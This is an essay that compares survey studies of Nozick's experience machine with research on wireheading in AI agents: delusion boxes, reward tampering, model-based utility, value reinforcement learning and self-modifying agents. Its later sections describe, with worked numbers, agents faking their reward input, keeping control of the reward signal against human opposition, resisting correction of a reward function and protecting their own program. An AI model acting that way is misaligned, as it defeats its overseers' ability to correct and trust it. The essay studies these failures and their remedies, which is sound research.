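Lorenzo Buscicchi's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience Machine*, presents the argument as two inferences to the best explanation. The first is that most people refuse to plug in because reality matters to them for its own sake. The second is that reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable. Surveys can test only the first inference.

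A simple model shows what they would have to measure. Let $g$ be the amount by which life in the machine is more pleasant than real life, and let $c$ be the value a person places on contact with reality. Let $s$ be the extra attraction of the life she already knows. Someone offered Nozick's machine refuses if

$$c + s > g.$$

Her refusal therefore shows only that $c$ and $s$ together exceed $g$. A person who placed no value on reality would also refuse if she were attached enough to her present life.

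In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) found that 84% of 79 people refused to plug into the machine Nozick proposed in 1974. According to Buscicchi, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Excluding them leaves about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 77% still refused. Poor imagination alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it may have influenced people who gave other reasons.

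### Waking up in the machine

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program in an experience machine, and to choose whether to stay connected or return to reality. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes a version in which anyone who stays forgets being asked.

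When De Brigard gave students no description of their real life, 54% chose reality. The figure was 13% among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers's conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), report 24 students per condition, so the percentages represent 13, 3 and 12 students. Buscicchi reports only the 13%, which makes the effect of reversing the choice look larger than it was, because prison gives people an extra reason to reject reality.

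De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In the reversed case the attachment $s$ favours the machine, so people choose reality only if $c > g + s$. Half of the Monaco group stayed in the machine even though reality offered them great wealth, which suggests $s$ can be large. But the results also partly support Nozick, because when De Brigard said nothing about real life, just over half of the students gave up everything familiar for it without any promise of more pleasure. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better.

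Independent evidence for the bias comes from a study cited in Weijers (2013), *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. Only about 10% did, although about half should have wanted to if they had no attachment to what they held. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the attachment need not be irrational, because a person who leaves the machine loses her friends, family and familiar places, which she can reasonably want to keep.

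### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the attachment by asking people to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life and will not remember choosing. About 55% said the machine would be best for him.

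That is roughly 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's offer. Weijers attributes 16 points of the increase to removing irrelevant worries from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality. The last change, which is the direct correction for the status quo, accounts for less than a third of the increase.

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that people who send Boris to the machine may still value reality, just less than a large amount of pleasure, so that $c$ is positive but smaller than $g$. To test this, Cosker-Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 (90%) chose reality.

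People give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it in case she is wrong. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Cosker-Rowland also didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which Buscicchi considers a severe mistake. However, participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The study is good evidence that most people place some value on reality, but it doesn't measure how much.

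The table shows what each version requires for a person to choose reality.

| Version | Chooses reality if | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer, tested by Weijers | $c + s > g$ | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | $c > g + s$ | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | $c > g + s$, with $g$ large | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life in Monaco | $c > g + s$, with $g$ negative | 50% |
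| Boris, happier in the machine | $c > g$ | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | $c > 0$ | 90% |

The samples and stories differ too much for us to estimate $c$ from these figures. Still, neither hedonism nor status quo bias explains all six rows. Most people seem to value reality, but many would trade it for enough pleasure or for the life they know. Nozick was therefore probably right that reality matters to people, but his original result exaggerates how much.

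Philosophers do not seem to be much better judges. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested whether philosophical training protects against these biases. Philosophers answered different versions of the story only slightly more consistently than other people did. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread or resisted some part of the story.

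### Pills, families and pure pleasure

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted the experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. Part of the difference may be that swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. But Buscicchi points out that people also give up less with the pill. It alters how they feel and leaves their perception of the world intact, so they lose only the fit between their feelings and their situation. If people accept the pill more readily because it leaves them in touch with the world, the result supports Nozick.

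Weijers later ran two online surveys, which he presented in 2018. In the first, 42% of 140 people said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that simulated improved versions of everyone they liked. In the second, he told 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Acceptance rose to 68%.

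The machine offers the same experiences in both surveys, so the 26-point increase must come from the change in real life. Life without family and friends is probably less pleasant, which would also give a hedonist a reason to plug in. Participants would also have lost people they were attached to, and if real company is what matters, a machine that only simulates those people cannot make up for the loss. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers concluded that people want their experience of existing relationships to continue, and that reality matters less to them than Nozick supposed. However, 32% of participants still chose reality without their family and friends.

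K. Inglis (2021) used a scenario with no simulated world. Students at a Chinese university read about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant, drug-like pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. Since the question concerned everyone's future, moral objections may have influenced the answers more than views about what is good for oneself.

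In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again uses the reversed choice against Nozick and adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment.

### How the reward-seeker's choice differs

In the model, a reward-seeking agent has $c = 0$ and $s = 0$ by definition. It values only future reward, so once it is sure of the delusion box, it uses the box whenever $g$ is positive. If it learned that the box had faked all its past rewards, as in De Brigard's story, it would still choose whichever option gives more reward from then on.

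The agent can know everything that Nozick's chooser knows. The chooser can foresee that the machine will give her the feeling of friendship without a friend. Because she judges the machine by what she cares about now, she can count this as a loss even though she will never notice it. The agent can also predict that its work in the inner environment will stay undone. But this prediction affects its choice only if the unfinished work will lower its later rewards, and the box prevents that.

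The chooser also has to forget that she plugged in, because her enjoyment of success depends on believing it is real. The agent has no reason to forget the box or to hide the rest of the world from itself, because a reward of 1 counts as 1 whatever the agent believes about its source.

This makes the reward-seeker's use of the box more like taking Hindriks and Douven's pill than entering Nozick's tank. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, which Ring and Orseau likened more closely to human drug users, are more like someone entering the tank because they blind themselves. But they remember programming the box, so they are not deceived as Nozick's customer is.

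The chooser in the 1989 version also decides only once and can never reconsider, whereas the agent decides again in every cycle. It could switch the filter off at any time, but by its own measure it never has a reason to. The 1974 customer is somewhat closer to the agent because she comes out every two years and learns the truth, but she might refuse the next programme if she still valued reality.

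In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) used himself as an example. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and relationships. Like someone deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine, he judges that future by what he cares about now, and he proposed giving agents utility functions that do the same.

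The addict's case adds a danger that the other two lack, which is that the addict's values change. Nozick's customer can keep her values while falsely believing that her life satisfies them. The reward-seeker keeps both its values and its true beliefs, and uses the box because it provides exactly what the reward-seeker values.

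## Agents that value the world rather than their input

People who refuse Nozick's experience machine judge a future by what would happen in it, whereas AIXI judges one by the percepts it would bring. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the difference with an AI whose trainers reward it for putting an apricot on a plate. The trainers have one way of earning the reward in mind, but an advanced agent would find others, such as taking over the reward channel. The main repairs are meant to remove the agent's reason for tampering with its input, though it would still be able to.

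### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. He based the idea on his own thinking. When his dogs are out of sight and silent, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this belief rather than from anything he sees or hears. When he watches a film, he sees and hears events that he knows are make-believe, so they don't affect his beliefs about the dogs.

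Let $q$ be the most probable model given the history $h$, and let $z$ be a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The utility of the history is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

The agent cannot see $z$, so it averages its score over the hidden states that are possible under the model.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why an agent that values the world gains nothing by faking its input. A lamp in another room can stand in for his abstract variable. Every fourth step, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. At each step, the agent guesses the lamp's next state and scores 1 if it is right. The agent watches the lamp through a camera, and a delusion box lets it replace the camera's picture.

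With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on the three steps when the lamp cannot change and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. With the box always on, it never learns the results of the tosses and averages 0.5. An agent that compared its guesses with the picture would prefer the box, because it could make the picture match every guess.

| | Average score if the picture counts | Average score if the modelled lamp counts |
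|---|---|---|
| Box off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Box always on | 1 | 0.5 |

The score has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A picture of a lit lamp is good evidence that the lamp is lit if the delusion box is off, but worthless if the box is on, and the agent can distinguish the two cases only by its record of actions.

The agent has a reason to look at the lamp only when it needs the information. Once it has seen the result of a toss, it could, without losing anything, turn the box on until the next toss. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would see no value in further observations.

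The method also depends on the quality of the agent's model. The designer cannot refer to the lamp in advance, because the agent has not yet learned a model with a lamp in it. The utility function therefore starts as a description, "the environment variable that is observed", and after a training period the agent looks for something in its model that fits. By then it must have learned that the lamp and the picture are different things. It can learn this by turning the box on for a step or two to change the picture, then turning it off. The lamp's old state reappears, so something other than the picture must have stored it. An agent that never tried this might model only the picture. The description would then fit the picture, and faking it would score 1 again.

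A description can also fit nothing in the agent's model, or several things. Hibbard's other example uses "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only if there is exactly one such variable. A more realistic description is "John Smith is healthy". The agent has to find both John Smith and his health in a model that did not exist when the designer wrote the description. If the agent can't find them, it fails or keeps searching. Even when the description fits, the model may be wrong. For example, if random events coincide with the agent's actions, the agent may conclude that it controls something it cannot affect.

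A description that fits the model now may stop fitting after further learning. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that the lamp is on as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes the first number as the probability that the lamp is on will now get 10% instead of 90%, although nothing in the world has changed.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples rather than a general proof. He expects it to work for agents built for the physical world, where designers know roughly what the agent will find, but not in arbitrary environments. This makes the proposal hard to apply to AIXI. AIXI's formula could use such a score, since $u(h)$ is still a function of the history and Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to a wide class of such functions. But AIXI would have to find the lamp in infinitely many programs, each of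 which may represent the lamp differently or not at all.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Hibbard's designer has to describe the goal, which is difficult if the goal is something like making people happy. Trainers who give rewards only have to react to what they see. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this advantage by treating the reward as evidence about a utility function that the agent doesn't know. A trainer sees the state of the world and sends the utility of that state as a reward, but a delusion box may change the reward before it reaches the agent. The agent takes one action, receives one reward and works out which utility functions could have produced it.

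This change does not help by itself. After a reward $r$ in state $s$, the only utility functions left are those that give $s$ the value $r$, so the agent's expected utility is $r$ and it makes the same choices as a reward-seeker.

Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its trainer wants it to win and a 1/3 chance that its trainer wants it to lose. A loss is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and an undecided game is worth 0 in both. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its own reward at 1. Only a trainer who wanted a loss would reward it with 1, so the agent expects the reward it fixed to make it certain that it was supposed to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1.

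Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two probabilities. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive the reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of the box. $C(r \mid s)$ is the total prior weight of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its reward fixed at 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1 while $C$ gives it 1/3, so the constraint rules the plan out. An honest loss satisfies the constraint but is worth only 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the undecided game. The designer does not have to list the actions that count as cheating.

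The constraint works because it stops the agent from expecting its own action to shift its beliefs about the goal. Take a utility function $u$ with prior weight $C(u)$, which gives the state $s$ the value $u(s)$. Any reward other than $u(s)$ rules it out. If the reward is $u(s)$, Bayes' rule divides its weight by $C(u(s) \mid s)$, the total weight of the functions that remain. The agent expects this reward with probability $B(u(s) \mid s)$, so the weight it expects $u$ to have afterwards is

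$$B(u(s) \mid s) \cdot \frac{C(u)}{C(u(s) \mid s)} = C(u),$$

because the constraint makes the two probabilities equal. The value of an action $a$ is then

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to $s$. The received reward no longer appears, so faking it gains nothing. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your estimate of the chance that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

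Some faults can pass the test. If the chess agent considered both goals equally likely, a device that swapped rewards of 1 and −1 would leave both probabilities at 1/2, and the agent would learn the opposite of what its trainer wanted. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to install such a device, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't do so by accident.

They also ran a simulation in which the agent could move directly to any of 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four settings of the box: honest, reversed, always −3 and always 3. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, and there were ten possible utility functions. The reward-seeker always chose a state with the box set to 3. The constrained agent derived its prior over utility functions from two honest states that the experimenters had selected. Under most parameter settings, the constraint then left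 it only honest states to choose from.

The experiment mainly confirms the algebra in a case where the designers could supply honest examples. Each honest state gives at most seven equations, one for each possible reward. Two honest states were therefore enough for ten utility functions, but a realistic number of utility functions would need many more. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate match between $B$ and $C$ would be good enough, and how to extend the constraint from one action to a whole lifetime.

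### Scoring plans by the current reward function

A delusion box falsifies the information used to compute the reward. An agent could also alter the program that computes the reward from this information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed both problems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. For the second, they adopt a remedy from Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, in which the agent scores all future states with its current reward function.

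Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in use at step $t$, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ the reward it gives to the state $S_t$. At step $k$, an ordinary reward-seeker maximizes the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

A new function that always pays the maximum would add nothing to the second sum.

In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks there, but the initial reward function gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The function is corrected if the agent crosses the user's square. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by standing on a particular square. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can move all of them.

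| Agent | What it does | Reward received per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes future reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses the current function and ignores changes to it | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

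Neither of the agents that use the current function tampers with it to get a higher reward. But the agent that plans for changes protects a faulty function, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. The agent that ignores changes plans on the false assumption that it will always act on its present function, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the user, and it accepts correction.

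These results hold only if the reward function affects nothing except the agent's own choices. For example, if other agents can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for changes might also alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

Using the current function does not solve the delusion box problem. If the function counts the diamonds in a camera picture, the agent can stick a photograph of a diamond on the lens, and the function will count it. To prevent this, the function has to score the agent's beliefs about the room, as in Hibbard's proposal. The photograph doesn't change those beliefs, because the agent knows that it covered the lens and remembers where the real diamond was.

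### Whether data can separate the world from the signal

Hutter later co-wrote a paper that casts doubt on learning a goal from rewards at all. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out that trainers give an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is good. The agent may conclude instead that its trainers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and "no observation can refute that".

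In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera pointed at the box sends the number to the agent. Under the world reading, the agent's goal is to raise the number on the box, while under the signal reading it is to raise the number the camera sends. As long as nobody interferes with the camera, the two numbers are the same, so both readings fit every observation.

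If the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box showed 0.6, it would receive a reward of 1, as expected if reward is the number the camera sees. An agent that only wants to maximize the reward it receives would conclude that the number the camera sees is what matters. An agent that treats rewards as evidence about what people want could conclude that the card had only made the reward unreliable as evidence.

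This difference matters a great deal for the agent's choices. Suppose it has 100 steps left, can keep the box at 0.6 by honest work, and gives the signal reading a probability of $p$. If it accepts the card test as decisive and the test costs one step's reward, testing is worthwhile when

$$99\,[\,p + 0.6(1-p)\,] > 60,$$

or when $p$ exceeds about 0.015. Now suppose it thinks that no test can settle the question, and that keeping the card in place against human opposition would take all its effort and let the box fall to 0. Faking is then worth $p$ per step and honest work is worth 0.6 under either reading, so it fakes only if $p$ is above 0.6.

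Ambiguous data alone therefore don't make an agent tamper with its reward. For that conclusion, the argument also needs these assumptions:

- The agent thinks of the signal reading. AIXI would, since its hypothesis class contains every computable environment.
- Its prior does not strongly favour the world reading.
- It can test the readings cheaply. If people would shut it down for touching the camera, a test could lose it everything.
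- Some available action gives it control of the reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this need not hold for a program with a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could give an advanced agent many more.
- It can overcome human resistance. Towards AI's summary of the paper lists the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible.

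The most direct reply is to reject the assumption about the prior and build in a preference for the world reading. Hibbard's descriptions do this, and so does a well-chosen class of utility functions in value reinforcement learning. But Everitt and Hutter warn that the class may include a function that values the received reward itself, which would fit every reward, faked or not. They suggest that this function's prior weight may be too small to matter. If it had a weight of 0.95 and the remaining functions gave a state less than 1, then with the reward fixed at 1, $B$ would be 1 and $C$ would be 0.95. The exact constraint would still rule out faking the reward, but an agent that tolerated errors of 5% would allow it.

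The designer cannot leave this choice to the data. To learn what people want from what they say or do, an agent needs a rule that connects their behaviour to their wishes. It never observes the wishes, so it cannot check the rule. AIXI's formula already fixes the choice, because it adds up the rewards the agent receives.

Another reply is that trained agents don't have to pursue reward. According to *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an agent can model its reward and use that model for something other than pursuing reward. This may be true of many trained systems, but Cohen and colleagues consider an idealized agent that plans towards a goal it infers from its observations.

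They also discuss, and have concerns about, five ways to avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization (choosing at random among the better actions from a trusted range), risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. A myopic agent that cared only about its next reward would not give up a step to rig the camera, but it would not carry out long projects for its trainers. A risk-averse agent could judge each plan by the worst plausible reading. In the example, faking would then score 0 and honest work 0.6, so the agent would work honestly at any $p$, provided it still considered the world reading plausible.

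An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers its goal from people's behaviour instead of from rewards. However, it sees that behaviour through its sensors, and Everitt and Hutter point out that it may alter its sensory input so that the evidence favours an easier goal.

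## Agents that can rewrite their own code

An agent that covers its own camera or edits its reward function still picks its next action with the same program. On a physical machine, that program is stored in memory, where other machines may be able to read it, faults or attackers can overwrite it, and the machine itself may be able to change it. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's program but not alter it. In the second half of the paper that introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the program as well. In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, imagined AIXItl running on a simulated robot in a game it could win only by rewriting itself.

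### The Simpleton Gambit

When the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, the agent alone decides whether to keep its current program or switch to another. Because the environment can read the chosen program, it can reward the agent for being a certain kind of program, regardless of what the agent does.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the problem with a story in which a Nobel Prize winner you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you your choice of happy, all-knowing or immortal forever. The operation will also make you as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it will go wrong. *Simpleton Gambit*, a short reference entry by AlexMennen, gives a version for agents, in which an agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by changing itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action.

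Suppose a reward-seeker has 100 steps left and its current job gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It receives an offer of 1 per step if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that outputs the same action forever. The agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability $p$ and expects no reward if it is false. Its expected reward is $100p$ if it accepts and 50 if it keeps its job, so it accepts if $p$ is greater than 0.5. An agent that understood the danger of dropping the anvil faced the same bet.

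The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the agent must decide at once. If the offer stays open, an agent that knows it cannot undo the modification has good reason to investigate first. Suppose ten steps of investigation at the ordinary reward would show whether the offer is genuine. Investigating first is then worth $50 + 45p$, which is more than declining for any $p$ above zero and more than accepting immediately unless $p$ is above about 0.91.

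Accepting a genuine offer is rational by the agent's own standard. Its utility counts rewards, and intelligence matters to it only as a way of getting them. If a stone would receive more reward than a genius, the agent does best by becoming a stone. Its utility has no term for whatever might make a person refuse even a certain offer, such as a wish to go on understanding things. As AlexMennen's entry points out, the danger lies in a mistaken belief that the offer is genuine, because the agent can then do nothing to recover. (The agent gives up its program here and still judges the result by its old utility; Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, also consider changes to the utility function.)

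The other three agents from the delusion box paper accept or refuse depending on what they value and whether a simpleton could receive it. The goal-seeker accepts even if there is only a small chance that the offer is genuine, as it did with the delusion box, provided the environment would show a simpleton the required readings much sooner than honest work could produce them. Once the readings have appeared, the agent no longer needs its intelligence, because the goal counts only once.

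More surprisingly, the knowledge-seeker can accept too. Its utility depends on how many hypotheses the history rules out, and the history grows even if the program that receives it understands nothing. Suppose the world contains a string of 20 binary digits. The agent can look at one digit per step, and the environment offers to show it two per step if it becomes a simpleton. After ten steps, the simpleton would have seen all 20 digits, leaving one possible string out of about a million, while the intelligent agent would have seen ten, leaving about a thousand. If the offer were false, the simpleton would see nothing and all the strings would remain possible, so the knowledge-seeker accepts only if $p$ is at least about 99.9%.

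The prediction-seeker is the doubtful case. In a deterministic world, it gains little from the operation because its errors eventually stop anyway. If the operation also removes the code that makes predictions, the resulting simpleton scores nothing.

### When the environment can write the program

In Ring and Orseau's second model, the agent's output has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the program it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation, which passes through the box, and a program $c_t$, which the agent will run. $c_t$ may be the proposed program, a damaged copy of it, or a different program. Its text is stored in the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes it.

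The agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ by

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hao.$$

The sum runs over every observation $o''$ and program $c$ that the environment may return. In the bracket, $u$ is the utility of the new history $h'$, and $w$ is the weight of that step. The last term is the value of the future if the agent takes the action $c(h')$ chosen by the returned program.

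AIXI's formula takes a maximum at that point, whereas this agent works out what its successor will do. If an action would make the environment return a program that always outputs 0, the agent takes into account the consequences of outputting 0 for the rest of its life. It can therefore foresee its own loss of control, which AIXI cannot do directly. Death in this model also differs from death as missing probability, because the percepts keep coming but the program that receives them no longer works towards the original utility.

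### Why a survival agent stops exploring

Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is identical to its first program, $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. The delusion box does not help this agent, because the box changes only observations. Under this utility, the agent would also refuse the Simpleton Gambit, however much reward it was offered.

According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one with two actions. Action 1 does nothing to the agent, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it at the next. The deletion works like a small punishment, and once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses 0 again. If the environment then changed its behaviour, the agent would never find out.

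A survival agent has some reason to explore, since it can plan better if it knows where the dangers are. For example, suppose it has 100 steps ahead and expects to lose 5 of them to some threat. It thinks there is a probability $b$ that action 0 now shields it from the threat, and that otherwise action 0 deletes it for one step as before. Trying action 0 is worthwhile if $5b > 1 - b$, or $b > 1/6$. If a few bad experiences have lowered $b$ to 0.1, the agent stops trying action 0, so its belief stays at 0.1 whether or not the shield exists.

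Ring and Orseau borrow the proof technique from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI, which can stop exploring for the same reason. So the weakness is not specific to survival agents, but a survival agent that stops exploring may miss the knowledge it needed to stay intact.

### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

A delusion box can lead a reward-seeking agent to choose actions by how safe they keep its program. For example, suppose an agent with 100 steps left can earn 0.5 per step in an office or 0.9 in a mine. At each step in the mine, there is a 1% risk that something replaces its program with a simpleton that earns nothing. The office is worth 50 and the mine about 56, so the agent chooses the mine. With a working delusion box, it can set its reward to 1 per step in either place, which makes the office worth 100 and the mine about 63. The agent then chooses the office because its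 program is safer there and the difference in wages no longer affects its reward.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 6 is that, in a special case, the optimal reward-seeker is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The argument goes in two directions. While its original program is running, the agent keeps the box set to a reward of 1. If anything has replaced the program, the reward is 0. A reward of 1 therefore means the same as an intact program, and the two agents have the same utility. It relies on these assumptions:

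- The agent's program can only be the original or one particular simpleton, which always takes action 0, makes the box output 0 and asks to remain a simpleton.
- The box always works, and the environment never stops the original program from using it.
- The agent can fake its reward without hiding anything else from itself. The rest of the observation, including the true reward, still gets through.
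- Both agents know their true environment and have nothing to learn.
- Both look equally far ahead and give each step within that horizon equal weight.

Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility by the program the environment returns at the current step, but their argument matches the reward to the program from the previous step. The two sums differ only at the ends of the horizon, so the mismatch should rarely matter to an agent that looks far ahead.

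Other assumptions matter more. If the environment gave a simpleton a reward of 1, as in the gambit, a reward of 1 would no longer imply that the original program was running. Even then, a reward-seeker with a reliable box would have no reason to accept the gambit, because the box already gives it the maximum reward. The equivalence would also fail if the box worked only in the mine, since the agent might then accept the danger to reach it. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly and to become identical in the limit, but they don't prove this, and a learning agent may stop exploring before its behavior converges.

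The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker fit the pattern less well, because an agent that sees only its own fake readings cannot see a threat coming. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker will either pursue its goal honestly or first find a safe state and use the box there. It could make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. In a special case with a simpleton that lets all true observations through, the prediction-seeker also needs to stay intact, because a complex world would otherwise cause it many errors. But watching for danger causes errors too, so the agent has to balance present accuracy against longer survival.

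Ring and Orseau conclude that all three agents become "mere survival agents". Their argument supports this for the reward-seeker in the special case, makes it plausible for the prediction-seeker, and leaves it open for the goal-seeker.

### Why the knowledge-seeker has to take risks

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler, related agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. They assume that this agent would receive only predictable zeros if its program were replaced. It therefore has to keep its program to score, but survival alone is not enough, because it also scores nothing where its inputs are predictable.

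Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent can spend 100 steps in an empty bunker or in a corridor where half of the observations surprise it and each step carries a 1% risk of losing its program. A survival agent would stay in the bunker. The knowledge-seeker chooses the corridor, because the bunker is worth 0 to it and the corridor about 31. A delusion box that it programmed itself cannot surprise it, so it has no safe and unlimited source of utility. It would still prefer a safe corridor with the same surprises, and Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" than it was without the threat to its program.

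Orseau told Muehlhauser that most agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they already know, whereas a knowledge-seeker achieves its goal by exploring. Unlike the survival agent, it therefore has a motive to try the neglected action 0 in Statement 5, though a severe enough danger could still deter it.

The knowledge-seeker protects its program when it needs that program to obtain information. This explains two results that seem to conflict. The agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit, where the environment shows a simpleton more than it shows an intelligent agent, but protects its program in the argument for Statement 7, where a simpleton sees only zeros.

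### The precommitment game

AIXItl has no output that stands for its next program. Soares argued in 2014 that this makes it fail in situations where it has to change its own code. His example takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move about, carry cargo, run programs on small computers and inspect each other's computers.

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player chooses Rob's program and scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega carries shields, so Rob can't take the cargo by force. Omega will drop its \$100 at the third step, but only if Rob has visibly committed to dropping its \$1 at the same time.

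Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl to predict what Rob will do, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer, R0 to R7. R0 to R2 hold the running program, the input and the output. R3 must be empty, and R4 must hold the command to drop the cargo. R5 must hold a loop that waits for the next step, R6 a few instructions that send the command, and R7 another waiting loop. Rob may run anything after the last loop and store anything in its other registers. The check rejects some robots that would have kept the bargain but never accepts one that would break it.

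A short script can win by following these rules. The table compares it with AIXItl sending the same commands to Rob's motors.

| Step | Winning script | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Moves right |
| 2 | Puts the registers in order and passes the check | Leaves its own program in the registers and fails the check |
| 3 | Drops \$1 while Omega drops \$100 | Drops \$1 while Omega keeps \$100 |
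| 4 | Picks up the \$100 | Finds no \$100 to pick up |
| 5 | Returns to the left cell and scores 100 | Returns to the left cell and scores at most 1 |

AIXItl can't be expected to know the rules on its first try, so Soares has the game repeat forever and preserves the state of Rob's computer between rounds. Rob can read Omega's code, so AIXItl may learn exactly what the check requires. Even then, it can write only to the output register, and no sequence of motor commands will make R3 to R7 pass the check while AIXItl occupies the machine. The best it can do is keep its \$1.

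Soares admits that one can invent an environment to punish any given agent, but replies that this one does not single out AIXItl, since Omega trades with any robot whose registers meet its requirements. He also grants that the winning script is not intelligent at all. He disputes the idea that AIXItl is the best possible agent of its size and speed. Hutter's theorem compares programs that act through the same channel from outside the world, and it doesn't apply to machines whose code is part of the world.

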